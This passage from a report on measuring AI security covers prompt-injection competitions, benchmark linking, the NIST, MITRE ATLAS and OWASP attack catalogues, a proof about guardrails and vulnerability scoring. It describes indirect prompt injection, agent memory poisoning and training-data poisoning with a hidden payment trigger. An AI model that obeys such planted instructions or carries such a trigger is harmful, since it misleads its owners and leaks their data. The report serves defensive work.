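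*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts only 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best model from any other company. A lead like that gives a laboratory a reason to train on its share of the attacks. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times.

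Laboratories can also learn from the Arena indirectly. Gray Swan offers developers an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains partly on techniques from the competitions. Reflection used Shade to test its model throughout development, so it could see how the model responded to Arena-style attacks without having the original attack texts.

Influence over the scenarios is harder to detect. The Claude models were the most robust overall in a competition that Anthropic had proposed. But Meta and Amazon also helped with the scenarios, and their models were among the easier ones to break, so helping evidently did not guarantee a good result. The choice of scenarios still affects the results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used other tools. The competition had 8 scenarios of the first type and 18 of the second, and a different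 mix would have changed Gemini's overall rate.

The organisers gave the models false names that differed between participants, so nobody could single out a particular company's model. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Government institutes commented on the scenarios and the scoring, and they can check the published rates against the full data. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan (2025) also had the UK and US institutes help to judge the entries. Gray Swan keeps the items in its current benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data, but running a new round is still the surest protection because a laboratory can't train on attacks that nobody has written yet.

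### A consumer price index for attacks

New rounds keep the attacks current but make it hard to tell whether agents are becoming safer. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) in a contest that spring. In the Arena's first edition later that year, the rate was 3.2%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the contests had different models, scenarios and participants, and only the second required attacks to stay hidden.

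Going back to a fixed test would not help. When Reflection ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on other developers' open-weight models, the attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against two models and 0.1% against a third, so the test can no longer rank them. Some tests stop being useful almost immediately. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built to measure AI hacking skills.

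Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index. A statistical office tracks the cost of a basket of goods and changes the basket as people's shopping changes. Similarly, the benchmark's maintainers would update a representative set of tasks as systems and attacks change. They cite intrusion detection, where researchers used datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets had become obsolete within two years. The paper mainly concerns tests of agents that look for software vulnerabilities, but tests of resistance to attack become outdated for similar reasons.

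Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss several sources of fresh tasks. Live tests, like bug bounties, use real systems in their current state, so the tasks are always up to date. However, a test might damage a working system, and nobody can repeat it later under the same conditions. In generated tests, AI agents find vulnerabilities in recent code and turn them into tasks for other agents. This is cheaper than employing experts, and the tasks can get harder as the agents improve. But the agent that writes a test may share the blind spots of the agent that takes it, so Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using a variety of models and training data. OpenAI has already moved towards generated attacks for prompt injection. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had outgrown the usual robustness tests and that the company had trained a model to attack them instead.

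A mixed test combines a stable set of tasks, for comparison over time, with a changing set taken from recent vulnerabilities and competitions. Abdelnabi and colleagues think this may be more practical than a purely live test. But they also argue that the risk of developers tuning their models to a test grows as the test ages, which implies that the stable part will lose its value. They suspect, too, that a model can gain from knowing a test's format even if it has never seen the questions.

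The Arena's averages weight each scenario by how often participants chose to attack it, whereas a price index weights each product by how much people spend on it. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the weights largely reflect their preferences. Making the averages representative would require data on the attacks that agents face in everyday use.

### Linking an old edition to a new one

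When a statistical office changes its basket of goods, it can price the old and new baskets for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. Testers can do the same if they run at least one model on both editions of a test. Suppose 10% of the old attacks and 30% of the new ones succeed against model A. Its successor, model B, is tested only on the new attacks, and 15% succeed.

| | Old attacks | New attacks | Raw series | Linked series |
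|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | not run | 15% | 15% | 5% |

The raw series uses the edition that was current when each model came out. It rises from 10% to 15%, which makes B look worse than A, although B's rate is half of A's on the same attacks. The linked series applies that ratio to the old scale:

linked rate for B = A's old rate × (B's new rate ÷ A's new rate) = 10% × (15 ÷ 30) = 5%

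The raw change is the product of a change in the attacks and a change in the models:

15 ÷ 10 = (30 ÷ 10) × (15 ÷ 30) = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

The new attacks succeed three times as often as the old ones against the same model, but the new model halves their success rate, so attacks now succeed one and a half times as often as before. The linked series helps show whether developers are making progress. A certifier should set the pass mark on the raw rate, because 15% of current attacks will succeed against B regardless of the linked series.

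Linking assumes that B would also have halved A's rate on the old attacks, which nobody has tested. The result also depends slightly on the linking method, since applying the change in odds instead of the change in rates would put B at 4.4%.

Training on the old attacks biases the link. Suppose that an earlier model, Z, had a rate of 20% on the old attacks, and that A would have had the same rate if its developer had not trained it on them. The training cut A's rate to 10% but did not help against new attacks. The linked series for Z, A and B is then 20%, 10% and 5%, a fourfold improvement. Without the training, it would have been 20%, 20% and 10%, a twofold improvement. The linked rates of all models after B will also be too low by half, even if their developers never train on a test.

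A new model also has an advantage when the attacks were written for its predecessors. In the Arena's reruns, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But 344 of the 2,679 attacks were in the collection because they had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants could not attack Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 344 had worked again, the older model's rate on the rest would have been about 37%, so most of the gap would remain. The reruns did not measure how Gemini 3 Pro would fare against people trying to break it.

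Testers can reduce these biases by linking rounds through several models, including some whose developers never received the attacks. In a competition with human attackers, testers would have to enter an old model again in the new round. Open-weight models suit this because their developers cannot withdraw or change copies the organiser already holds.

### NIST's unreleased test data

Keeping the test data secret is a more direct way to stop developers from training on it. In July, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on unreleased data. Organisations can submit an original dataset and a task to learn how leading models perform, and developers can submit a model to learn how it compares with others. NIST acts as a neutral host and plans to publish a leaderboard that includes the uncertainty of each score. It says in its *FAQs* that it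 will protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme does not test security yet. It began with three tests and results from one model. The programme's page describes all three tests as image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually, but the pace depends on its capacity and how many organisations take part. It also cautions that a model's results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

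A similar programme could be useful for a threat baseline. Agencies and companies that see real attacks could contribute them without publishing them, and developers could not train on them. But the test would still be static, and outsiders who can't see the attacks would have to rely on NIST to notice when they become outdated.

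## Catalogues of attacks on AI: NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

Anyone who builds a test first has to decide which attacks to include. Many people start from a catalogue, which names known attacks, explains how they work and usually suggests defences. NIST publishes one for AI, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes another called ATLAS. The volunteers of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publish ranked lists of ten risks. None of these includes a pass mark. Standards committees use them to agree on names and look for gaps, so an attack missing from the catalogues can easily be missing from a standard too.

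### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's catalogue covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It began in October 2019 with a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Four of the five authors worked at MITRE. NIST never finalised that draft, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it. In January 2024, NIST published the first final edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, who now included two authors from the security firm Robust Intelligence.

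The next edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, came out in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor under a new number, SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. Slides from a talk, Vassilev (2025), *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, describe the catalogue as "maintained annually", but the two finalized editions came out 14 months apart, and the new draft followed 20 months later.

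The team compiled the 2025 edition by reviewing the research literature and consulting specialists, then revised it after public comments. The edition sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three are most of what someone needs to write a threat model. The edition also introduced a numbered index of attacks so that other documents can cite them precisely. For example, indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. It is listed under availability, integrity and privacy because a hidden instruction can disable an assistant, make it mislead its owner or make it leak the owner's mail.

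The 2025 edition had a full section on indirect prompt injection but less than a page on the security of agents, where it described research as in its early stages. The new draft concentrates on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors wrote it, and all five had worked on the previous edition. It also replaces the 2025 edition's "AI systems" with "SI systems", for super intelligence, which is an awkward change for a document meant to give the field a common language.

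### MITRE ATLAS and its case studies

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers behave inside ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is a grid in which each column is a tactic, something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. The entries below it are techniques, or ways of achieving it. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* explains that an injection can give an attacker a first foothold and also help with later steps, so the technique appears in several columns.

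ATLAS also contains case studies of particular attacks. Some of these attacks had real victims, and others were demonstrations by researchers or red teams. Outsiders can propose case studies, techniques and defences through the website. The catalogue has grown quickly since MITRE (2021) launched the site. The first two rows below come from MITRE's release notes, and the third from CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*.

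| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | about 101 | – | 57 |

In November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced that it had worked with Microsoft to add attacks on generative AI to ATLAS. It added attacks on agents in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, such as planting text in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using the agent's own tools to send data out. ATLAS covered agents in detail 14 months before NIST's draft did.

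MITRE used to update ATLAS about once every three months on average, with one gap of seven months. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has now moved to monthly releases. MITRE has also begun to publish rapid reports on new incidents, and in February, Sundar (2026) presented an investigation of attacks on the AI agent OpenClaw.

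### OWASP's lists of ten

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on language models in August 2023. Volunteers proposed 43 threats and voted to reduce them to ten, with prompt injection first. The prompt injection entry already covered instructions hidden in web pages and files. Prompt injection stayed first in the next edition, released in November 2024 and labelled 2025. OWASP added entries on leaked system prompts and on weaknesses in the databases from which assistants retrieve text, and it dropped "insecure plugin design".

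OWASP published a guide to threats against agents in February 2025 and a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, whose first entry is "agent goal hijack". Vassilev's slides list the guide among the results of NIST's collaboration with OWASP's generative AI project, so the two organisations' catalogues are not independent of each other.

A list of ten is easy to remember and to put in a contract. But OWASP has to remove or merge an entry whenever it adds one, so a risk can drop off the list while remaining just as serious. If a standard requires protection against "the OWASP Top 10" without naming an edition, its requirements change whenever the list does.

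### From an attack to a security control

A catalogue of attacks affects security only when someone connects its entries to safeguards. *SAFE-AI*, written at MITRE by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), does this for people who assess US government systems. These assessors work from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which had no edition for AI when *SAFE-AI* came out in April 2025. *SAFE-AI* divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls for each part and the risk that would remain. It also identifies 100 controls that AI might affect and includes interview questions for assessors to ask about them.

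Data poisoning shows how the map works. Suppose a company trains its email assistant on old messages from its staff. An outsider sends the staff messages in which an odd phrase always goes with an approved payment, hoping that the assistant will learn the connection. If it does, the phrase becomes a hidden trigger. ATLAS calls this technique "Poison Training Data" and numbers it AML.T0020. SAFE-AI's row on data poisoning leads from that number to these controls:

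| Part of the system | Controls | What they require, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | SC-7, SC-8 | Guard the network boundary and protect data in transit |
| AI platform | none | |
| AI model | SC-8 | Protect data in transit |
| AI data | AC-14, CM-7, SC-8, SI-4, SI-10 | Limit what people can do without logging in, switch off unneeded functions, protect data in transit, monitor the system and check inputs |

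For the company, SI-10 probably matters most, since the poisoned messages arrive as ordinary mail and encryption in transit does not stop them. Kressel and colleagues also recommend cleaning and validating all data before use, but warn that this can fail if the "ground truth" data used for comparison is incomplete or unrepresentative.

The map does not specify how much poisoned data the system must withstand. According to Vassilev's slides, an attacker must control about 0.001% of the training data, or ten messages in a million. A company could install an input check that satisfies its assessor on SI-10 but detects none of those ten messages.

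### When the catalogue changes under the map

The ATLAS grid printed in SAFE-AI has 52 distinct techniques. By May 2026, ATLAS had about 101, so roughly half of them could not have been in the map. All 15 of the agent entries from September 2025 are missing. One is the poisoning of an agent's memory, in which an attacker gets an email assistant to store a false instruction that it will follow in later conversations. Some of the controls in the map might help against this attack, but no row links them to it, so an assessor can answer every question in the map correctly without considering it.

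MITRE also renames techniques. SAFE-AI's grid includes "LLM Plugin Compromise", which MITRE renamed "AI Agent Tool Invocation" five months later. A search of the current catalogue for the old name may find nothing. A link that uses the technique's number can still work after the change, but someone still has to check whether the old controls fit an entry that is now about agents' tools.

ATT&CK's maintainers make this work easier. In April 2026 they split Defense Evasion, one of the catalogue's main tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) points to guidance on moving to the new tactics and provides a machine-readable list of changes. A company can use such a list to find which of its links to ATT&CK need review.

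More frequent releases keep ATLAS current, but they make every mapping based on it go out of date sooner. If ATLAS changes monthly and an agency reviews its controls every three years, the controls can fall up to 36 releases behind. A standard could record which release its controls cover and require someone to review the changes in each new one. Most changes would need no new control, so the review would take much less work than rewriting the standard.

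### Vendors and the 2017 OWASP draft

Some of the organisations that help write these catalogues sell protection against the attacks in them. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their work on ATLAS, including five banks and the security vendors CrowdStrike, Fortinet and AttackIQ. MITRE developed ATLAS's agent techniques with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and maintains its own public list of attacks on them. One advantage of NIST's index, according to Vassilev's slides, is that industry can use it to build products that check compliance. Security vendors have inside knowledge that a catalogue needs, but they benefit when it gives official standing to a problem their products address.

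OWASP had a public dispute about this in 2017, over its oldest list, the Top 10 risks for web applications. Dave Wichers led the project, and Jeff Williams was the list's other main author. Their April 2017 draft added an entry called "insufficient attack protection", for applications that cannot detect and block attacks as they happen. One remedy it suggested was software that runs inside an application and stops attacks on it. Williams had co-founded Contrast Security, which sold such software and had grown out of Aspect Security, the consultancy where Wichers worked.

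Critics said that the entry would steer buyers towards Contrast's product. They also objected that it described a missing defence rather than a flaw in the application, as the other entries did, so an application with no flaws would still have failed it.

Wichers and Williams wrote in the draft that they had considered such an entry for years, and that the data they had collected showed most applications lacked even a basic ability to detect and respond to attacks. The draft also named other remedies, including web application firewalls and AppSensor, a free OWASP project, so a company could have met the requirement without buying anything from Contrast. The commercial interest was real, but it doesn't show that Wichers and Williams were wrong about the risk.

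OWASP dropped the entry and changed how it compiled the list. Andrew van der Stock took over the project and brought in three co-leaders. They asked again for data and moved the discussion to a public website. For the final edition, in November 2017, the team chose eight entries from data on more than 100,000 applications and the other two from a survey of over 500 practitioners. One of the two survey entries, "insufficient logging and monitoring", covers the detection of attacks, which was part of the disputed entry, without requiring a product that blocks them.

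The new process made it harder for one firm to shape the list, and it took seven months. It also relied on data that hardly existed for AI when OWASP began its list for language models, so OWASP started that list from proposals and votes.

### A proof that no set of guardrails is enough

Even a catalogue free of commercial influence would have to keep changing. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, offers a mathematical argument for this. The argument concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that determine which prompts an AI system will accept. It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no fixed set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics, and uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin.

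Vassilev assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy divides prompts into those it allows and those it blocks. A checker reads a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

Vassilev first shows that the policy must block infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest blocked prompt, an attacker could put a harmless request about the weather in front of it and tell the system to ignore that request. The result would be a longer prompt with the same effect. The main argument then concerns the length of the computer programs that can print a given prompt:

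1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. As there are infinitely many blocked prompts, some of them need a program longer than n bits. For such a prompt x, the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits" is true.
2. Suppose the checker can verify a statement of this kind. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof for some x. The program then prints x.
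3. This program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, and some fixed code of c bits. Its length is therefore about c + log₂ n. If c is 10,000 and n is 20,000, the program has about 10,015 bits.
4. The program is shorter than n bits, yet it has printed a prompt that supposedly needs a program longer than n bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement, although some of these statements are true.

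In its announcement of the result, NIST concludes that for any AI system, some prompt will make it break its rules. The steps above prove less than that. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is harmful. It could block x without any information about the programs that print it, and in the proof x is a prompt that the policy already blocks. Vassilev moves from the theorem to successful attacks in a single sentence, but that step needs a further assumption, such as that the system allows any prompt it can't prove is forbidden. If a system refused every prompt, it would be useless, but no prompt could make it break its rules.

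Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so short programs might be able to print all the blocked ones. If they can, the statement about x is false and the checker correctly rejects it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, but it doesn't reveal a gap in the guardrails. Vassilev's stronger point is the practical one that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

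The argument shows that no list of exact attack texts can be final, because anyone can lengthen a text on it. The broader claim that no useful set of rules stops every attack rests more on experience, because a single rule can cover infinitely many texts. For example, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks.

A working attack may still be hard to find. A safe with a ten-digit code always has a number that opens it, but someone who tries one number per second may need up to 317 years to find it. Vassilev similarly notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding an attack and that updating the rules makes their work harder.

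### Making attacks cost more than attackers can spend

In NIST's announcement, Vassilev proposes that red teams continually search for new attacks before criminals find them, that developers update the guardrails against each discovery, and that operators limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

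This is a more useful aim for a standard than perfect security, because a tester can estimate a cost. But the estimate has to allow for reuse. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find an injection that works on one popular email assistant, and each successful use brings in $2,000. The attacker breaks even after 25 victims:

victims needed to break even = cost of finding the attack ÷ gain per victim = 50,000 ÷ 2,000 = 25

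If the developer blocks the attack after ten victims, the attacker loses $30,000. If the same text also works on other companies' assistants, the attack may reach thousands of victims before every company blocks it. Updating quickly and sharing information about new attacks can therefore do as much as a stronger filter to make crime unprofitable.

Vassilev also speaks of making attacks "financially prohibitive". How much that takes depends on the attacker's budget and on what they stand to gain. A criminal gang will stop when attacks are no longer profitable, but an intelligence service may spend millions to read one minister's mail without earning anything from it. A threat baseline built on this idea would need a separate cost for each type of attacker it covers.

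### Existence without frequency

The catalogues would be of limited help in setting such numbers. An entry shows that an attack exists and how it works, but seldom what resources it requires, how often people try it or how often it succeeds. In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how an organisation uses its system.

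ATLAS comes closest with the maturity labels that MITRE added in September 2025. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels help defenders with little time decide what to deal with first. But a single incident is enough for a technique to count as realized, so an attack that criminals tried once in 2023 and abandoned can have the same label as one they use every day.

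Counting case studies would not solve the problem because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, published research covers only a fraction of real attacks. That fraction is also unlikely to be representative, since researchers prefer to write about new techniques and victims often have reasons to keep quiet. If a third of ATLAS's case studies involved prompt injection, the share among all attacks on AI could still be higher or lower.

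Several organisations want to fill the gap with incident reports. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among the priorities for AI security, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. In September 2024, MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing scheme, which its Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed. The Center (2024) explains that trusted contributors submit technical accounts of real incidents and receive anonymised accounts from others. It compares the scheme to a system that airlines and regulators use to share safety data. Anonymity should encourage companies to report attacks they would not announce publicly.

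The US government is at an earlier stage. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about the resulting report, still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

A scheme that collects only successful attacks would leave the frequency unknown even if it worked well, because the number of reports depends on three things:

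reported incidents = attempts × probability of success × share of successes reported

Suppose a scheme receives ten reports of successful attacks on email assistants in a year. Those reports could come from 1,000 attempts, of which 1% succeeded and every victim reported it, or from 250 attempts, of which 40% succeeded and only one victim in ten reported it. The assistants are far weaker in the second case. If the count doubles to 20 the next year, that could mean more attacks, better attacks or a larger share of victims reporting them.

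To tell these apart, a scheme would also need data on how many attempts failed and how many systems its contributors were monitoring. Developers and email providers could supply some of this from their logs, although they can count only the attempts they recognise. Defenders of ordinary software already have such records, because security products on many networks log attempts to exploit known flaws.

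## Scores for software vulnerabilities: CVSS, EPSS and the known-exploited list

Thanks to these records, ordinary software has the most developed numerical measures of threat in computer security. These measures help people decide which vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) to fix first. The choice matters because companies cannot keep up. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of hundreds of companies, which found that a typical company fixed only about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month.

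### Four measures of the same flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly known flaws identifying numbers, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that scanners, vendors' advisories and news reports can refer to the same flaw. MITRE runs the programme for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is a different body from CAISI. Software companies and other authorised organisations issue the numbers. The numbers do not indicate how dangerous a flaw is, but four other measures address that.

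| Measure | What it gives | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Severity, from 0 to 10 | Rarely, once someone has scored the flaw |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | Probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Daily |
| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities), CISA's catalogue | Whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw | When CISA adds an entry |
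| LEV (Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities), a NIST proposal | Probability that attackers have already exploited the flaw | Daily, if someone publishes it |

An analyst produces a CVSS score by answering questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is and how much damage it could do. A formula turns the answers into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. The score usually stays the same when someone publishes a working attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that an unexploited flaw in obscure software with a score of 9.8 is less dangerous in practice than a flaw with a score of 6.5 that ransomware gangs use all the time.

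### How EPSS learns from attack logs

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes EPSS free of charge. Jacobs and colleagues describe its third version, which they trained on logs from Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, all of which have sensors around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published.

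For each flaw, the model uses 1,477 variables, such as its age, its vendor, its CVSS answers, how often people mention it on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on a year of data up to October 2022, had it score every flaw on 1 December and then checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. They judged the result by two ratios:

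coverage = exploited flaws on the to-do list ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws on the to-do list ÷ all flaws on the to-do list

| Rule for what to fix | Share of all flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same number of flaws | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS of 36% or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
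| On CISA's list | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| In Metasploit, a free attack toolkit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

Many organisations fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. In the month studied, this rule covered 82.1% of the flaws that sensors detected attackers trying to exploit, but it required fixing 110,000 flaws, or 58.1% of the total. Fewer than 8,000 flaws were attacked that month, so more than nine in ten of the fixes were for flaws with no detected attacks. EPSS achieved the same coverage with just under 14,000 fixes.

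The comparison favours EPSS in one respect, because the same sensors supplied both the data used to train the model and the results used to judge it. These sensors recognise only attacks for which someone has written a signature, but they count attempts that fail or hit a machine without the flaw. They mostly watch computers that face the internet. Jacobs and colleagues consider the data representative of mass exploitation. If a spy quietly uses a flaw against three ministries, the attack may never appear in the data, although an investigation could put the flaw on CISA's list. EPSS therefore has an implicit threat model, in which the typical attacker is conspicuous and tries many targets.

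*Ties at the Top* (2026) compares CVSS and EPSS by a different outcome, whether CISA later adds the flaw to its list. It also addresses the problem that thousands of flaws can have the same CVSS score. Suppose a company can fix 100 flaws, and it has 40 that score above 9.8 and 600 tied at 9.8. If CISA later lists 12 of those 600, the company's 60 remaining fixes could catch anywhere from none to all 12, and would catch 1.2 on average if chosen at random. The paper holds the number of fixes constant and reports the whole range. It also discusses an earlier comparison by Koscinski and colleagues, which included every tied flaw among those to fix. In this example, that would catch all 12 but take more than six times the work.

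### From one month to a year

EPSS scores are probabilities, so people can combine them, and it is tempting to do this across time. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of exploitation each month. If the months are independent, then

probability of exploitation within 12 months = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^12 = 21.5%

But the months are not independent. Attackers who have a working exploit tend to keep using it, so the flaws they attack in March are often the ones they attacked in February. A score of 2% is also an average over flaws that have similar inputs to the model. If attackers exploit the same two of 100 such flaws every month, only 2% of the flaws are attacked during the year. If they move on to two new ones each month, 24% are. The monthly average is 2% in both cases, and assuming independence gives an annual figure near the top of that range. The publication of exploit code can also raise a flaw's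 score from 2% to 60% overnight.

LEV looks backwards instead. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), by Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring, takes a flaw's past EPSS scores and combines them with much the same formula. If a flaw scored 1%, 5% and 20% at the start of three successive 30-day periods, the probability that attackers exploited it at some point is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80) = 24.8%

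Adding up the LEV probabilities of many flaws gives an estimate of how many of them attackers have exploited, which we can compare with the length of CISA's list. If 10,000 flaws had an average LEV of 30%, we would expect attackers to have exploited about 3,000 of them, and a list with 1,000 of those would be missing about two thirds.

LEV has the same problem with independence, which tends to make it too high. Another error makes it too low. According to a summary by CyberMaterial, Mell and Spring found that EPSS usually underestimates the probability of exploitation for flaws that attackers have exploited before. Nobody outside the security industry can tell which error is larger, and NIST acknowledges in its paper that it will need the industry's help to measure LEV's performance.

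### New versions and the company behind them

EPSS scores change daily, but the model changes every year or two. The table shows each version's accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect model scores 1, and a random guess scores the share of flaws that attackers exploited. The last column shows the cut-off that best balanced coverage and efficiency. The figures for versions 1 to 3 come from Jacobs and colleagues, and those for versions 4 and 5 come from Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which describes a measure of the same kind.

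| Version | Date of test | Accuracy | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2022 | 0.300 | 20% |
| 2 | December 2022 | 0.429 | 16% |
| 3 | December 2022 | 0.780 | 36% |
| 4 | May 2026 | 0.514 | – |
| 5 | May 2026 | 0.633 | – |

The drop from 0.780 to 0.514 doesn't show that EPSS version 4 was worse than version 3, because they were tested on different flaws, attacks and data. Random guessing would have scored about 0.04 in the first test and 0.025 in the second. Versions 4 and 5 were given the same test, so their scores do show that version 5 is better. The same kind of overlap lets testers link two editions of an attack competition.

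The cut-offs cause more trouble for a standard, because the best threshold can change when EPSS is updated. A rule written for version 2, such as "fix everything above 16%", would have stopped giving the best balance when version 3 came out, even though the flaws themselves had not changed. Version 5, released in June 2026, recalibrated the probabilities again. An organisation that writes an EPSS threshold into its policy should record the version and recheck the threshold when the model changes. A rule that sets the number of flaws to fix, rather than a threshold, would keep the workload steady.

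Empirical Security, a company whose team helped create EPSS, generates the scores that FIRST publishes. It sells hourly updates and "version stability" to businesses, and its *EPSS Models* lists continued support for version 3 as a paid feature. The company therefore earns money both from keeping the scores current and from sparing customers the disruption of new versions. Under this arrangement, anyone can use the daily scores for free, and security firms have shared data they would not publish. But outsiders cannot retrain the model to check it, and they would have no easy replacement if one of the larger data suppliers withdrew.

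### The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then traditionally added a severity score, the type of flaw and a list of affected products in a format that scanning software can read. EPSS depends on this work. Version 3 took 1,299 of its 1,477 variables from the NVD, although many probably had little effect on the scores.

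In February 2024, NIST's contract for the analysts lapsed and the work almost stopped. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, which made it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement but did not have one until May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until that November. Meanwhile, CISA, which had paid about half of the database's costs in 2023, had ended its support.

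NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. This required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST gave priority to flaws on CISA's list, but its work on 34% of them was still late by the inspectors' standard of one weekday.

The inspectors also tested how consistently people apply CVSS. Three specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them assessing each one. The two gave identical answers for only eight of the 69 flaws completed, or 12%. Different answers can still produce similar scores, and NIST replied that its analysts have months of training and double-check their work. Still, the finding raises doubts about any standard that treats scores of 8.9 and 9.0 differently.

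The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that NIST should mostly stop scoring flaws that someone else has already scored. Nearly 80% of the organisations that take part in the CVE Program include scores with the flaws they submit, and many of them made the software. NIST objected that such scores may be biased, but gave the inspectors no evidence. A vendor often knows its own product best, but it also has a reason to understate how serious a flaw is. If trained people disagree this often, a score one point too low would be hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion.

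NIST had already changed its policy in April, when it announced that it would add details only to priority flaws, such as those on CISA's list or in software it considers critical (NIST, 2026). It no longer routinely gives its own score to a flaw that already has one. It moved the backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", so most of those records may never get the missing details. Users can email NIST to ask it to add details to particular flaws. In August, NIST asked the public how to rebuild the database with more automation, and comments closed on 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

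### More flaws and less time to fix them

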